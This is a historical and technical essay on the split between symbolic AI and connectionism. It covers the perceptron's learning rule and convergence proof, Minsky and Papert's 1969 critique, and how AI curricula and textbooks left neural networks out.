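# Symbolic AI and Connectionism: How the Two Were Taught Apart and How Neural Networks Became Machine Learning

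## Symbolic AI and connectionism, and what GOFAI means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. Since the 1950s, researchers have mostly taken one of two approaches. Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit expressions that a person can read, such as rules or statements in logic, and reasons by applying rules to them or searching among them. Connectionism builds intelligent behaviour out of many simple linked units, and experience adjusts the strengths of the links. Researchers call such a model a neural network, after the nerve cells that suggested the design.

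From the 1960s to the 1980s, "AI" in most computer science departments meant the symbolic approach, and a student could finish a course in it without hearing of neural networks. Today people who say "AI" usually mean neural networks and little else. To understand this reversal, it helps to have a fairly exact idea of how the two kinds of program differ. A very small example shows most of the difference.

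### One task, two programs

Suppose a hospital wants a program to flag patients who may have an infection. Staff record three facts about each patient: whether there is a fever, whether the white-cell count is raised, and whether a wound is inflamed. (The medicine is a caricature.) A symbolic program for the job might hold two rules:

- IF the patient has a fever AND a raised white-cell count, THEN suspect infection.
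- IF the patient has an inflamed wound, THEN suspect infection.

The program compares the recorded facts with the IF part of each rule and draws that rule's conclusion when they match. A doctor supplied the rules and a programmer typed them in, and either can read and check them. Expert systems, the commercial AI of the 1980s, applied the same idea with hundreds or thousands of rules.

A connectionist program for the same job can consist of one unit. Each fact enters as 1 if true and 0 if false. The unit multiplies each input by a number, the input's weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Let the weights be 1 for fever, 1 for white cells and 2 for the wound, with a threshold of 2:

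1 × fever + 1 × white cells + 2 × wound ≥ 2 → suspect infection

The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed a unit of roughly this type in 1943 as a model of the nerve cell (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, *Neurons Spike Back*, 2018). The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built in the late 1950s, added a procedure for learning the weights.

Three yes-or-no facts allow eight possible patients, and the two programs agree on all eight, but one stores two readable rules and the other stores four numbers. No one has to supply the weights, because the unit can start with arbitrary ones and correct them using past records that doctors have labelled "infected" or "not infected".

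The difference matters when the programs make a mistake. Suppose a patient has an inflamed wound, no fever and a normal count, and turns out to have no infection. The doctor corrects the symbolic program by changing the second rule to "IF the patient has an inflamed wound AND a fever". The unit receives the patient as another labelled example. Its total of 2 was too high, so the learning procedure reduces the weight of every input that was on. Here only the wound input was on, and its weight drops from 2 to perhaps 1.5. Both programs now handle this patient correctly.

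The symbolic program and the unit can now disagree about other patients. If a patient has an inflamed wound and a raised white cell count but no fever, neither rule applies, so the program does not flag the case. The unit does, because its total comes to 2.5, although nobody decided that it should. If the flag is wrong, another correction of the same size lowers the wound's weight to 1 and the white cells' weight to 0.5. But then a patient with a fever and a raised count totals only 1.5, and the unit misses a case it used to catch. This is why training runs through the examples many times, and why it is difficult to change one of a network's answers without changing others.

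The historian Thomas Haigh draws much the same contrast in *The History of AI*. In the older AI, he says, humans "usually" formulate the rules and code the knowledge explicitly, while in the newer kind the system trains itself on a mass of data and the knowledge is spread across connection weights. The "usually" is needed because some symbolic programs learn their own rules. In both infection programs, a person still chose which three facts to record.

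### The physical symbol system hypothesis and its rival

Some of the founders of AI saw symbols as much more than a convenient way to write software. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote early programs for proving theorems and solving puzzles, made this view precise in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). The lecture defines a physical symbol system as a machine that contains symbols (physical patterns of any sort), expressions (symbols in some physical arrangement), and processes that create, modify, reproduce and destroy expressions.

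In Newell and Simon's account, an expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The system *interprets* an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process. In the infection program, the word "fever" designates a condition of the patient because the program's next step depends on that condition, and the program interprets a rule because it can carry the rule out. Newell and Simon also require that a symbol can designate any expression, that the system can create and change expressions in arbitrary ways, that expressions stay as they are until something changes them, and that there is essentially no limit to how many the system can hold. Any general-purpose computer comes close to meeting these requirements.

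Their hypothesis is that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." *Sufficient* means that any such system, if large enough, can be organised to show general intelligence. *Necessary* means that anything that shows general intelligence, including a human being, will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. By general intelligence they meant the scope of intelligence seen in human action. The hypothesis is much stronger than the familiar point that a computer can imitate any process that someone can fully specify, because it also implies that intelligent things contain a particular sort of mechanism. Newell and Simon compared it to the doctrine that all living things consist of cells. They added that it could be false, and that only evidence about the natural world could settle the matter.

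Connectionists deny the "necessary" half. On their view, as Cardon and colleagues describe it, thinking is a massively parallel calculation of elementary functions across a network, and meaningful behaviour appears only at the level of the whole network. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus (1988), in *Making a Mind versus Modelling the Brain*, trace this programme to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who argued in 1949 that learning works by changing the connections between neurons. Hebb also used the word "connectionism", which Rosenblatt took up in 1958. In a large network, the concept of infection may exist only as a pattern over hundreds of units, each of which also helps to encode other things, so the machine may contain no expression for it that anyone could read. The two sides disagree about whether symbols and rules describe the mechanism of thought or only approximate what some other mechanism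 does.

### Why McCarthy called it artificial intelligence

The name "artificial intelligence" is two decades older than the hypothesis, and it originally covered neural networks too. The mathematician John McCarthy coined the name in a 1955 request for money to hold a summer study at Dartmouth College (Computer History Museum, *Oral History of John McCarthy*, 2007). The request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), started from the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. It listed seven topics. The second included the speculation that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, which is close to the symbolic view. The third, "Neuron Nets", was about how to arrange hypothetical neurons so that they form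 concepts.

Two of the four proposers had worked on such nets. Marvin Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning by nerve nets and written a doctoral thesis on them. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM had simulated nerve nets on computers to test theories in neurophysiology.

McCarthy explained his choice of the name "artificial intelligence" about three decades later. Part of the reason was to escape association with cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines, led by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. McCarthy thought its concentration on feedback was misguided, and he wanted neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to have to argue with him. Cardon and colleagues cite this remark but go further, writing that McCarthy and Minsky coined the term to oppose the connectionism of early cybernetics. The 1955 proposal makes this hard to believe, and McCarthy recalled objecting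 to feedback and to Wiener, not to neurons.

Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM's *Conjoined Twins* that, in Newell's view, networks dropped out of AI when he and the other founders defined the field around manipulating symbols, in preference to approaches closer to cybernetic ideas about the brain. Newell described the field's history as a series of forks. At one of them, the people who worked on continuous systems went to electrical engineering departments, and the AI people went to computer science. He dated that fork to 1955, but he was writing in 1983, when it was clear which branch had prospered. It seems safer to say that the name came first and that the people who used it narrowed its meaning over the following decade. The statistician Michael Jordan remarked in 2018 that Wiener's agenda now dominates under McCarthy's label.

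### What GOFAI means

The philosopher John Haugeland gave the symbolic tradition its nickname, "Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence", or GOFAI, in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*. In the Eurozine interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, he described GOFAI as the first serious attempt to build machines with the general, flexible intelligence of ordinary people, a more specific meaning than programs with symbols in them. Its basic idea was that intelligence consists of a large stock of factual knowledge about the world and a flexible ability to think with that knowledge.

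In the book, GOFAI is a branch of cognitive science based on the theory that reasoning is computation, which Haugeland traced to Thomas Hobbes. He stressed that the theory has real content and might be false. He left out expert systems because their builders made no psychological claims for them. By this standard, the two infection rules are not GOFAI unless their author offers them as an account of how doctors think.

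Later writers dropped that condition. In *GOFAI* (2014), the philosopher Margaret Boden uses the label for classical symbolic AI, whether the aim is a useful product or a theory of the mind. Others use it much more broadly. *Why Did GOFAI become Gone AI?* (2025), a blog post by a former AI researcher, includes the whole knowledge-representation programme of the 1980s, along with fuzzy logic and Bayesian variants. *Why GOFAI failed* (2023), another blog post, even includes Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from the 2000s that picks moves in a game by sampling possible continuations at random and has little to do with Hobbes. Used this broadly, GOFAI means roughly "AI other than neural networks", with a suggestion of failure.

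Boden objects to using "AI" to mean only GOFAI, since connectionism, evolutionary programming and some kinds of robotics are also AI. McCarthy thought Haugeland had misdescribed AI from the start. He saw it as a branch of computer science that studies how machines can achieve goals, and thought it needed to assume only that computation can produce intelligent behaviour. He left the question of whether human brains work that way to psychologists and physiologists. *GOFAI Considered Harmful (And Mythical)*, a 2015 paper by the Yale AI researcher Drew McDermott, takes the view that the label does damage and that the school it names never existed.

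Calling GOFAI "mythical" seems too strong, because Newell and Simon did hold, in print, a theory of mind very like the one Haugeland described. McCarthy, who was just as central to the field, did not hold such a theory. Since the label fits only part of symbolic AI rather well, it is better to say "symbolic AI" when talking about programs and to keep "GOFAI" for the claim about minds.

### Where the line is hard to draw

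Some symbolic programs learn from data, as neural networks do, instead of being written by hand. A decision-tree learner, for example, takes the records of past patients, finds the question that best separates the infected from the rest, divides the records by the answer, and repeats the process within each group. Anyone can rewrite the resulting questions as IF-THEN rules. The tree counts as symbolic because the learner builds and changes readable expressions, whether or not a person wrote them.

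Some programs combine the two approaches. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s looked ahead through possible moves, which is typical symbolic search. It scored the resulting positions by a weighted sum of features, such as the number of kings, and adjusted the weights from experience much as the infection unit does.

It is harder to say whether a neural network is itself a physical symbol system, but Simon came to think it was. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) replied to researchers who claimed to have built systems that behaved intelligently without symbols, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks. The lowest control layer of Brooks's mobile robots turned sonar readings into a map every second and halted the robot if something lay dead ahead. Higher layers made it wander and explore, and the robots had no central model of the world. Vera and Simon still called them "very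 good examples of orthodox symbol systems". They argued that a symbol is any pattern that a system can tell apart from others and that denotes something, and that the robots convert sensor readings into such patterns, then convert the patterns into motor commands. They made the same argument about ALVINN, a neural network that steered a vehicle from camera images.

Dean Pomerleau, ALVINN's creator, and his colleague David Touretzky replied in *Reconstructing physical symbol systems* (1994) that Vera and Simon had "burst the seams" of the hypothesis by forcing the network into it. If every signal that carries information about the world counts as a symbol, the hypothesis no longer excludes anything. Its claim of sufficiency also becomes trivial, since physical symbol systems can compute whatever any computer can. That claim then holds "unless one is a dualist or some other sort of mystic"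 (quoted in Wikipedia's *Physical symbol system*).

They seem to have the stronger argument, and the 1976 definition is the best evidence for it. The definition requires expressions that the system can create and modify at will, in unlimited number. The infection unit has four numbers and cannot compose a fifth. The computer that simulates the unit does satisfy the definition, but it would do so whatever it was simulating.

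The dispute also undermines "subsymbolic", a popular word for networks. On Vera and Simon's broad reading, networks are already symbolic, so the prefix "sub" does not apply. Haigh points out that the word is also a problem for anyone who rejects Newell and Simon's claim that neurons were one possible medium for a symbol system, because that leaves no symbolic level for the network to lie beneath. The word has a clear sense only for those who expect networks to implement symbols. Touretzky (1987) took this view in *Issues in Symbol Processing*, suggesting that progress in connectionism might require "reimplementation rather than rejection of the symbolic level".

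### The story in outline

McCulloch and Pitts published their model neuron in 1943, and McCarthy named AI in 1955. Rosenblatt's perceptron drew wide attention around 1960, and in 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical critique of it. Cardon and colleagues compared citations to the two literatures and found that symbolic work was cited more from the mid-1960s until the early 1990s. In the 1980s expert systems boomed and then lost their market, while backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers, revived interest in neural networks. Machine learning took shape in the same decade as a mostly symbolic field and became statistical in the 1990s. A deep neural network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, and within a few years people were using the name AI for systems of that kind. Symbolic methods are still used in solvers, planners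 and proof checkers, which engineers now often combine with neural networks.

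## How the perceptron learned and what the 1969 critique proved

Frank Rosenblatt took his doctorate in psychology at Cornell in 1956 and went to the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, where his group built the Mark I Perceptron in the late 1950s. The US Office of Naval Research paid for it. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) reconstructed the history of the machine and the dispute over it from technical reports and interviews with participants.

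The machine had an "eye" of 400 photocells in a 20-by-20 square. The photocells were connected to 512 association units, each of which received signals from up to 40 photocells through wires that either added 1 to the unit's total or subtracted 1 from it. A unit with two adding wires, one subtracting wire and a threshold of 2 fires, meaning it outputs 1 instead of 0, only when light falls on both of the adding cells and not on the third. Rosenblatt's team wired these connections at random and did not change them afterwards. Rosenblatt wanted to show that a perceptron, unlike a digital computer, could work without a precise wiring plan. Some brain researchers of the time thought that the finer wiring of the brain was largely random too.

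Learning took place in the 512 adjustable weights between the association units and the eight response units, which gave the machine's answer. Each weight was a potentiometer (a variable resistor, like a volume knob) that a small electric motor turned up or down. The equipment filled a room. A machine with many thousands of weights would have been impractically large, and Rosenblatt urged other engineers to find a better device.

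In July 1958, before the Mark I existed, Rosenblatt and the Navy demonstrated a simulated perceptron on an IBM 704 computer at a press event in Washington. It learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of a field and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt later compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", although the same newspaper reported his prediction that perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names.

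A perceptron of this sort put two pictures in the same class when they lit many of the same photocells, so it did not group a square on the left with a square on the right. Rosenblatt admitted this in his technical papers from 1958 onwards.

### The learning rule, worked by hand

A response unit works as the hospital unit did, firing when its weighted total reaches the threshold *θ*. Call an input *v*, its weight *w* and the unit's output *o*, and call the right answer, which a teacher supplies, *t*. After each example every weight changes by

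change in *w* = *η* × (*t* − *o*) × *v*

where *η* is a step size that the experimenter picks. The bracket is 0 when the unit is right, so nothing changes. It is +1 when the unit should have fired and did not, and −1 when it fired and should not have. Inputs that were off keep their weights, since their *v* is 0. The hospital unit's threshold stayed at 2 throughout, but the threshold can learn as well: it drops by *η* when the unit should have fired and rises by *η* when it should have kept quiet.

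The OR function outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is on. In this example, both weights and the threshold start at 0, *η* is 1, and training cycles through the four cases in the order 00, 01, 10, 11. The table lists only the cases the unit gets wrong.

| Correction | Round | Inputs | Total | Threshold | Output | Right answer | New weights | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
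| 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |

Learning stops in the fourth round, when the unit gets every case right with weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1. Correction 2 breaks the answer that correction 1 had fixed, and correction 4 breaks the one that correction 3 had fixed. It is not obvious that a process like this must end.

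Rosenblatt proved the perceptron convergence theorem in 1960. If some setting of the weights would classify every example correctly, the error-correction rule will reach a correct setting in a finite time. This holds for any starting weights and any order of examples, as long as each example keeps coming back.

The standard proof treats the threshold as the weight on an extra input that is always −1, so the weights and threshold form one vector **w**. Suppose some vector **u** of length 1 classifies every example correctly with a margin of at least *γ*, and no input vector is longer than *R*. Training starts from **w** = 0 with a step size of 1. Each correction adds the input vector if the output should have been 1 and subtracts it if the output should have been 0, so the extent of **w** along **u** grows by at least *γ*. Because corrections happen only when **w** misclassifies an example,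 the change has no positive component along **w**, and the squared length of **w** grows by at most *R*². After *k* corrections, **w** extends at least *kγ* along **u** but is no longer than *R*√*k*, so *k* is at most *R*²/*γ*². For OR, weights of 1 and 1 with a threshold of 0.5 give a limit of 27 corrections, and the run above needed five.

In the same year Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford, and his student Marcian Hoff published their own rule for a similar unit, the adaline. Their correction was proportional to the difference between the unit's total and the desired answer, whereas Rosenblatt's was always the same size. "Adaline" stood for "adaptive linear neuron" until neural networks went out of favour and Widrow's group changed it to "adaptive linear element".

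### Why one unit cannot compute exclusive-or

The theorem is silent about problems that have no solution, and some very small problems have none. Exclusive-or is the function whose answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. For a single unit to compute it, the four cases require:

- both off, answer 0: 0 < *θ*
- only the first on, answer 1: *w*₁ ≥ *θ*
- only the second on, answer 1: *w*₂ ≥ *θ*
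- both on, answer 0: *w*₁ + *w*₂ < *θ*

Adding the two middle lines gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ 2*θ*. Since *θ* is positive, 2*θ* is greater than *θ*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ must exceed *θ*, which contradicts the last line. No weights satisfy every line, so the learning rule never stops correcting them.

A drawing with the four cases at the corners of a square gives the same result. A threshold unit can only divide the square with a straight line, and exclusive-or requires separating one pair of opposite corners from the other, which no straight line can do. A function is *linearly separable* if a straight line (or, with more inputs, a flat plane) can separate its true cases from its false ones. Of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, 14 are linearly separable. With three inputs the count is 104 out of 256, and with four it is 1,882 out of 65,536, or under 3%.

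All of this was known before 1969. J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or as an example in a 1961 review in the Proceedings of the Institute of Radio Engineers. He called the limits of single-layer networks extremely severe because the share of functions they can compute approaches zero as the number of inputs grows. He also wrote that networks with intermediate layers could compute any function, but that nobody had found a general way to train those layers.

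### What Minsky and Papert added

The four inequalities do not by themselves show that the Mark I could not compute exclusive-or. Its response units received signals from association units, not directly from the photocells, and one association unit that fires when both inputs are on is enough to make exclusive-or computable. A perceptron can compute anything if it has a large enough association unit for each task, but then the association units do all the computing. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert therefore asked how large those units have to be. "If we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory," they wrote in *Perceptrons* (1969). They defined the *order* of a perceptron as the largest number of retina points that feed any one association unit, and they considered a task suitable for a perceptron if the order could stay small as the retina grew.

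Parity, the task of deciding whether the number of lit points is odd, fails this test as badly as any task can. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute it only if at least one association unit takes signals from the entire retina. On the Mark I, that unit would have needed 400 wires, but each association unit had at most 40.

In outline, the proof starts with a perceptron that computes parity on *n* points, where no association unit takes signals from more than *k* of them. Each unit equals a weighted sum of simpler units, each of which fires when all the points in some group of *k* or fewer are lit. Parity does not change when points swap places, so averaging the perceptron's total over every rearrangement of the points keeps the answers correct. The averaged total depends only on *m*, the number of lit points. The number of groups of *j* points among *m* is a polynomial in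 *m* of degree *j*, so the total is a polynomial of degree at most *k*. As *m* runs from 0 to *n*, the right answer flips at every step, so the total must cross the threshold *n* times. A polynomial of degree *k* can cross a given level at most *k* times, so *k* is at least *n*. Exclusive-or is the case *n* = 2.

Their other famous case is connectedness, the question of whether a figure is all in one piece. Here the simplest proof restricts each association unit to a small circle of the retina and compares four figures. Three long horizontal bars, one above another, give a set that works. At the left end, a short stroke joins the middle bar either to the top bar or to the bottom one, and a similar stroke does the same at the right end. If both strokes go up, the bottom bar is loose. If both go down, the top bar is loose. If one goes up and one goes down, the figure is in one piece. The bars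 are long, so no association unit receives signals from both ends. Let *T* be the response unit's total when both strokes go up, and let *a* and *b* be the changes in the total when the left stroke and the right stroke flip. Then the unit needs

*T* < *θ*, *T* + *a* ≥ *θ*, *T* + *b* ≥ *θ*, *T* + *a* + *b* < *θ*

and this is impossible, because *a* and *b* must both be positive for the middle two to hold. Each local change is harmless evidence of connection, and the unit can only add them. For perceptrons with a limited number of wires but no limit on where they go, the proof took Minsky and Papert many months. The required order again grows without limit, and on a 100-by-100 retina some units must take in many hundreds of points.

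The book also compared perceptrons unfavourably with an ordinary serial computer, which needs only a simple program and very little memory to decide whether a figure is connected. The program finds a black square, marks all its black neighbours and their neighbours in turn, erases everything marked, and checks whether any black remains.

David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, answered the critique in a 1970 review. He wrote that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and can hardly tell which of the two spirals on the book's cover is connected, so a model of human perception ought to fail at these tasks too. As early as 1960, Rosenblatt had said his group hoped to duplicate human learning or at least to understand how it operates (reprinted in Dobson and Mosteirin's *perceptron*, 2025). Block's argument is fair for spirals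 and dots but much weaker for two plain blobs side by side, which anyone can see are two things. In 1962 Rosenblatt himself had listed the separation of figure from ground among the "most baffling impediments" to perceptron theory.

Block also objected that nobody in the field regarded the single-layer machine as more than a first step. He was clearly right, and the book contained little on machines with several adjustable layers. Minsky and Papert wrote that they saw no reason to expect the virtues of the simple perceptron to carry over to such machines, but they presented this as a conjecture, not as one of the book's theorems. They called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and allowed that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem.

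Readers drew false conclusions from Minsky and Papert's theorems, and the university course notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* list the two side by side. Readers took "No known efficient learning algorithm for multi-layer nets" to mean that none exists, and they took a theorem about perceptrons of bounded order to mean that neural networks are useless for vision. The confusion persists in Cardon and colleagues, who write that Minsky and Papert showed neural networks cannot compute exclusive-or, which is true of a single unit but not of networks.

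### Whether the book killed neural networks

Two of the three main American groups had already left the field by the time *Perceptrons* came out. These dates do not fit the usual story, in which Rosenblatt oversold his machine, Minsky and Papert refuted it, and the money went to symbolic AI.

Widrow's students tried to train networks with two adjustable layers. When the output was wrong, they looked for the smallest change to the first-layer units that would correct it, and changed the second layer only if nothing in the first worked. This procedure succeeded on a network of three units feeding one, but they found no general rule. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Meanwhile the single-layer rule was doing very well in adaptive antennas, which learned to ignore a jamming signal, and later in telephone modems. By about 1966 Widrow had stopped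 working on neural networks.

The other group, under Charles Rosen at Stanford Research Institute (SRI), had built a perceptron-like machine called Minos. Nils Nilsson, a member of the group, wrote in 1965 that there was no efficient way to train every layer of a layered machine. The group ran short of money at about the same time. It hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach its members the symbolic programming language LISP, and proposed a mobile robot to the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Rosen recalled that it took him a year and a half to two years to sell the robot, Shakey, partly because some of the people he had to persuade disliked perceptrons.

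The training problem and the awkward hardware would have slowed the field whatever Minsky did, but he was already criticising neural networks before 1969. He and Rosenblatt had been classmates at the Bronx High School of Science, and in the late 1950s and early 1960s people enjoyed watching them argue at conferences. Minsky's 1961 survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* argued that randomly wired nets could probably never recognise a figure in two separate parts. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought*, the main collection of early AI papers, because they found progress there "barely discernible", and textbook writers soon did the same. Papert arrived at MIT that year and began work on the book with Minsky. Both have said that they were worried about research money going to perceptrons.

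There was less of that money than the worry suggests. Marvin Denicoff, who handled such grants at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that the office could offer some $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt never won grants on ARPA's scale, and Denicoff insisted that Rosenblatt's failure to attract more money came well before the book: "that I know for a fact". A Cornell colleague, speaking after Rosenblatt's death, remembered grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year that had "melted like summer snow" after the Mansfield Amendment, which tied Pentagon research to military needs in the 1970 budget. The two accounts do not quite agree on the sums, but *Perceptrons* does not cut off the funds in either of them.

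James Fleck wrote in 1982 that ARPA had provided some 75% of all American AI funding for the ten years from 1964. This figure is often reported differently. Cardon and colleagues, citing Fleck, give it as the symbolic centres' share of ARPA and Air Force grants, but in the passage Olazaran quotes, Fleck was describing the whole field's dependence on one agency. Fleck added that ARPA preferred to concentrate its money in a few places, and that the price of computers shut other groups out. The symbolic centres at MIT, Carnegie and Stanford had computers, while the SRI group did not get one for its simulations until 1964, very late in the Minos project.

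It is hard to say how much additional funding would have helped. Marshall Yovits, who had funded the Mark I, thought a larger machine would have been pointless at the time. Widrow and the SRI group seem to have stopped more because of technical failure than lack of money, though money seems to explain well where Rosen's engineers went next.

*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) examines how people came to read the proofs as showing that the whole approach had to be abandoned. Olazaran argues that this "official history" resulted from symbolic AI becoming an institution with its own authorities and its own system for allocating resources. Researchers in the young field needed their approach to be the only credible way to build intelligent machines, and a refutation of the alternative served that need. In 1976, Newell and Simon cited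 the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their own hypothesis.

Two details support him. Rosenblatt was open about his machine's defects. His 1962 book *Principles of Neurodynamics* listed fifteen open problems, including how to train earlier layers. Overselling also did no comparable harm to symbolic AI. Life magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Rosen thought the article contained rubbish but had brought Shakey useful notoriety.

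Olazaran's account is weakest in its general theory, which holds that technical superiority always results from winning a controversy and never causes the win. The parity theorem was true no matter who won. But no theorem extended the result from the single-layer perceptron to neural networks in general. Olazaran explains that broader conclusion by institutions and money, and few other explanations are as good.

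Minsky gave two accounts of the book's effect that are difficult to reconcile. In 1981 he told the New Yorker's Jeremy Bernstein that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons up to 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those". Some years later he told Olazaran that the perceptron project "was really dead" by the mid-1960s, and gave SRI as a good example. Olazaran's interviews favour the second account. The book itself probably discouraged people who might have returned to the field in the 1970s. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on networks at MIT from 1967 to 1975, complained of Minsky and Papert's "political hostility" and said that everyone who managed to stay in the field felt its dampening effect.

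Rosenblatt was still planning a perceptron that would see, hear and speak, called Tobermory after the talking cat in a story by Saki. He also spent time on memory experiments with rats and on a method for detecting planets around other stars. He died in a sailing accident in Chesapeake Bay on 11 July 1971, his 43rd birthday. Block's review remained the only formal answer to *Perceptrons* from Rosenblatt's camp.

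### Minsky and Papert's defence

When neural networks came back, Minsky and Papert reissued the book in 1988 with a new epilogue. In a separate defence, the odd but rather winning *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) retells the story as Snow White. Cybernetics has two daughters, one who models the brain and one who writes programs. The second grows jealous over the coffers of "Lord DARPA" (ARPA's later name) and sends two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, to kill her sister, but the heart they bring back is a pig's.

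Papert conceded that there was "some hostility in the energy behind the research", and that he and Minsky had thought money and effort were being wasted on misleading practical applications. He still thought so in 1988. But he denied that they had meant to kill the field. By his count, more than half of the book reported surprising things that perceptrons can do, such as a small one easily telling triangles from squares. He and Minsky had wanted to ask what networks are good for, not whether they are good, and to build a theory of why some tasks are so much more demanding than others. In Papert's view, the culture of AI valued only universal mechanisms, so people took a study of perceptrons' limits as a condemnation of them.

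Papert illustrated the method with a 1980s network that learned exclusive-or after 2,232 training steps. Believers could be impressed that it learned at all, and sceptics could be struck by how slowly it learned, but Papert wanted a theory that would explain why it took that many steps.

This describes the best of the book well, and the parity proof is a fine example. It explains less well how the misreading came about. Minsky and Papert themselves used the word "sterile" and gave no proof for their doubts about multilayer machines, so the verdict did not originate in AI's culture.

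By about 1990 Minsky was arguing, in *Logical vs. Analogical*, for systems built from diverse parts, some connectionist and some symbolic. He never accepted that a different way of training had overcome the old limits, and in *The problem with perceptrons*, an interview recorded in January 2011, he blamed that belief on a "false rumor". He said that networks that only pass signals forward from layer to layer cannot learn to count the objects in a picture, and that a machine needs internal loops to do it.

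Minsky's claim is wrong as an unqualified statement about what such networks can compute. A network can compute parity, meaning whether the number of lit points is odd or even, with one hidden unit for every point of the retina. The first unit fires when at least one point is lit, the second when at least two are, and so on, and their connections to the output have alternating weights of +1 and −1. The total is 1 for an odd number of lit points and 0 for an even number. The claim is still partly right, because every one of those units takes signals from the whole retina and a larger picture needs more of them. A machine with a loop, by contrast, can scan a picture of any size point by point and keep track of its parity with a single bit of memory.

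## How AI textbooks left neural networks out, 1968 to 1992

Researchers who read *Perceptrons* knew what Minsky and Papert were criticising, but many students who took up AI over the next twenty years never heard of neural networks because their courses and textbooks left them out. A fairly small group of people decided what those courses covered, and their choices spread through graduate training, textbooks and recommended syllabuses.

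### From three laboratories to the model curriculum

American AI research developed mainly at three universities. McCarthy and Minsky founded the MIT group in 1958, Newell and Simon worked at what became Carnegie Mellon University, and McCarthy had moved to Stanford by 1962. Carnegie and Stanford each set up a computer science department in 1965, so the founders of AI also helped to establish computer science, the discipline that would teach it. McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon were among the eleven people who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in its first decade. By then, Haigh observes in Communications of the ACM, all four had come to believe in techniques that manipulate symbols.

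Their students continued to lead the field. In the lecture *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh cites a count by Pamela McCorduck, an early historian of the field, of the nine invited papers at the 1977 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, for which nearly a thousand people had registered. Simon and his former students Edward Feigenbaum and Harry Pople gave three, one of Feigenbaum's students gave another, and Minsky and McCarthy gave one each.

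There were no AI textbooks until the 1970s, and teachers relied on anthologies. The main one, Feigenbaum and Feldman's *Computers and Thought* (1963), left out neural networks. Haigh thinks the editors' choices must have had the most influence on inexperienced teachers and at less prestigious universities.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society for computer scientists, began publishing model curricula in 1968. Haigh traces how they treated AI in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. One of the 22 undergraduate courses in the 1968 curriculum was "artificial intelligence and heuristic programming" (heuristics are rules of thumb that guide a search). The ACM recommended it only for master's students and for undergraduates concentrating on theory. In the course description, the ACM called the subject "essentially descriptive" and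 suggested that teachers survey various accomplishments.

Ten years later AI was a standard elective covering knowledge representation, search and system architecture. The core course on data structures included LISP, the language of most AI programs. In 1988 a task force led by the computer scientist Peter Denning named AI and robotics as one of nine core areas of computer science. The detailed 1991 curriculum from the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society made AI and robotics one of ten areas that every student should cover and gave them nine lecture hours, about as many as databases.

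Universities were free to ignore the advice in these documents. Haigh suspects that middling universities followed it most closely, since they could hire across a range of subjects but lacked the confidence of Stanford or MIT to design degrees around their own experts. If so, the curricula mattered most where teachers depended on textbooks. The number of students was also growing quickly, with American universities awarding 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 in 1980–81.

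### Winston, Nilsson and Rich

Haigh counted seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. Their eight authors all held degrees from MIT or Stanford. Three had written their doctoral theses under Minsky, and four were working at SRI, where Rosen's engineers had given up their perceptron-like machine for the robot Shakey.

Patrick Winston's *Artificial Intelligence* (1977) was the most widely used of the seven. It did not mention neural networks, although Winston directed MIT's AI laboratory and specialised in machine learning and computer vision, two subjects that people now associate almost entirely with neural networks.

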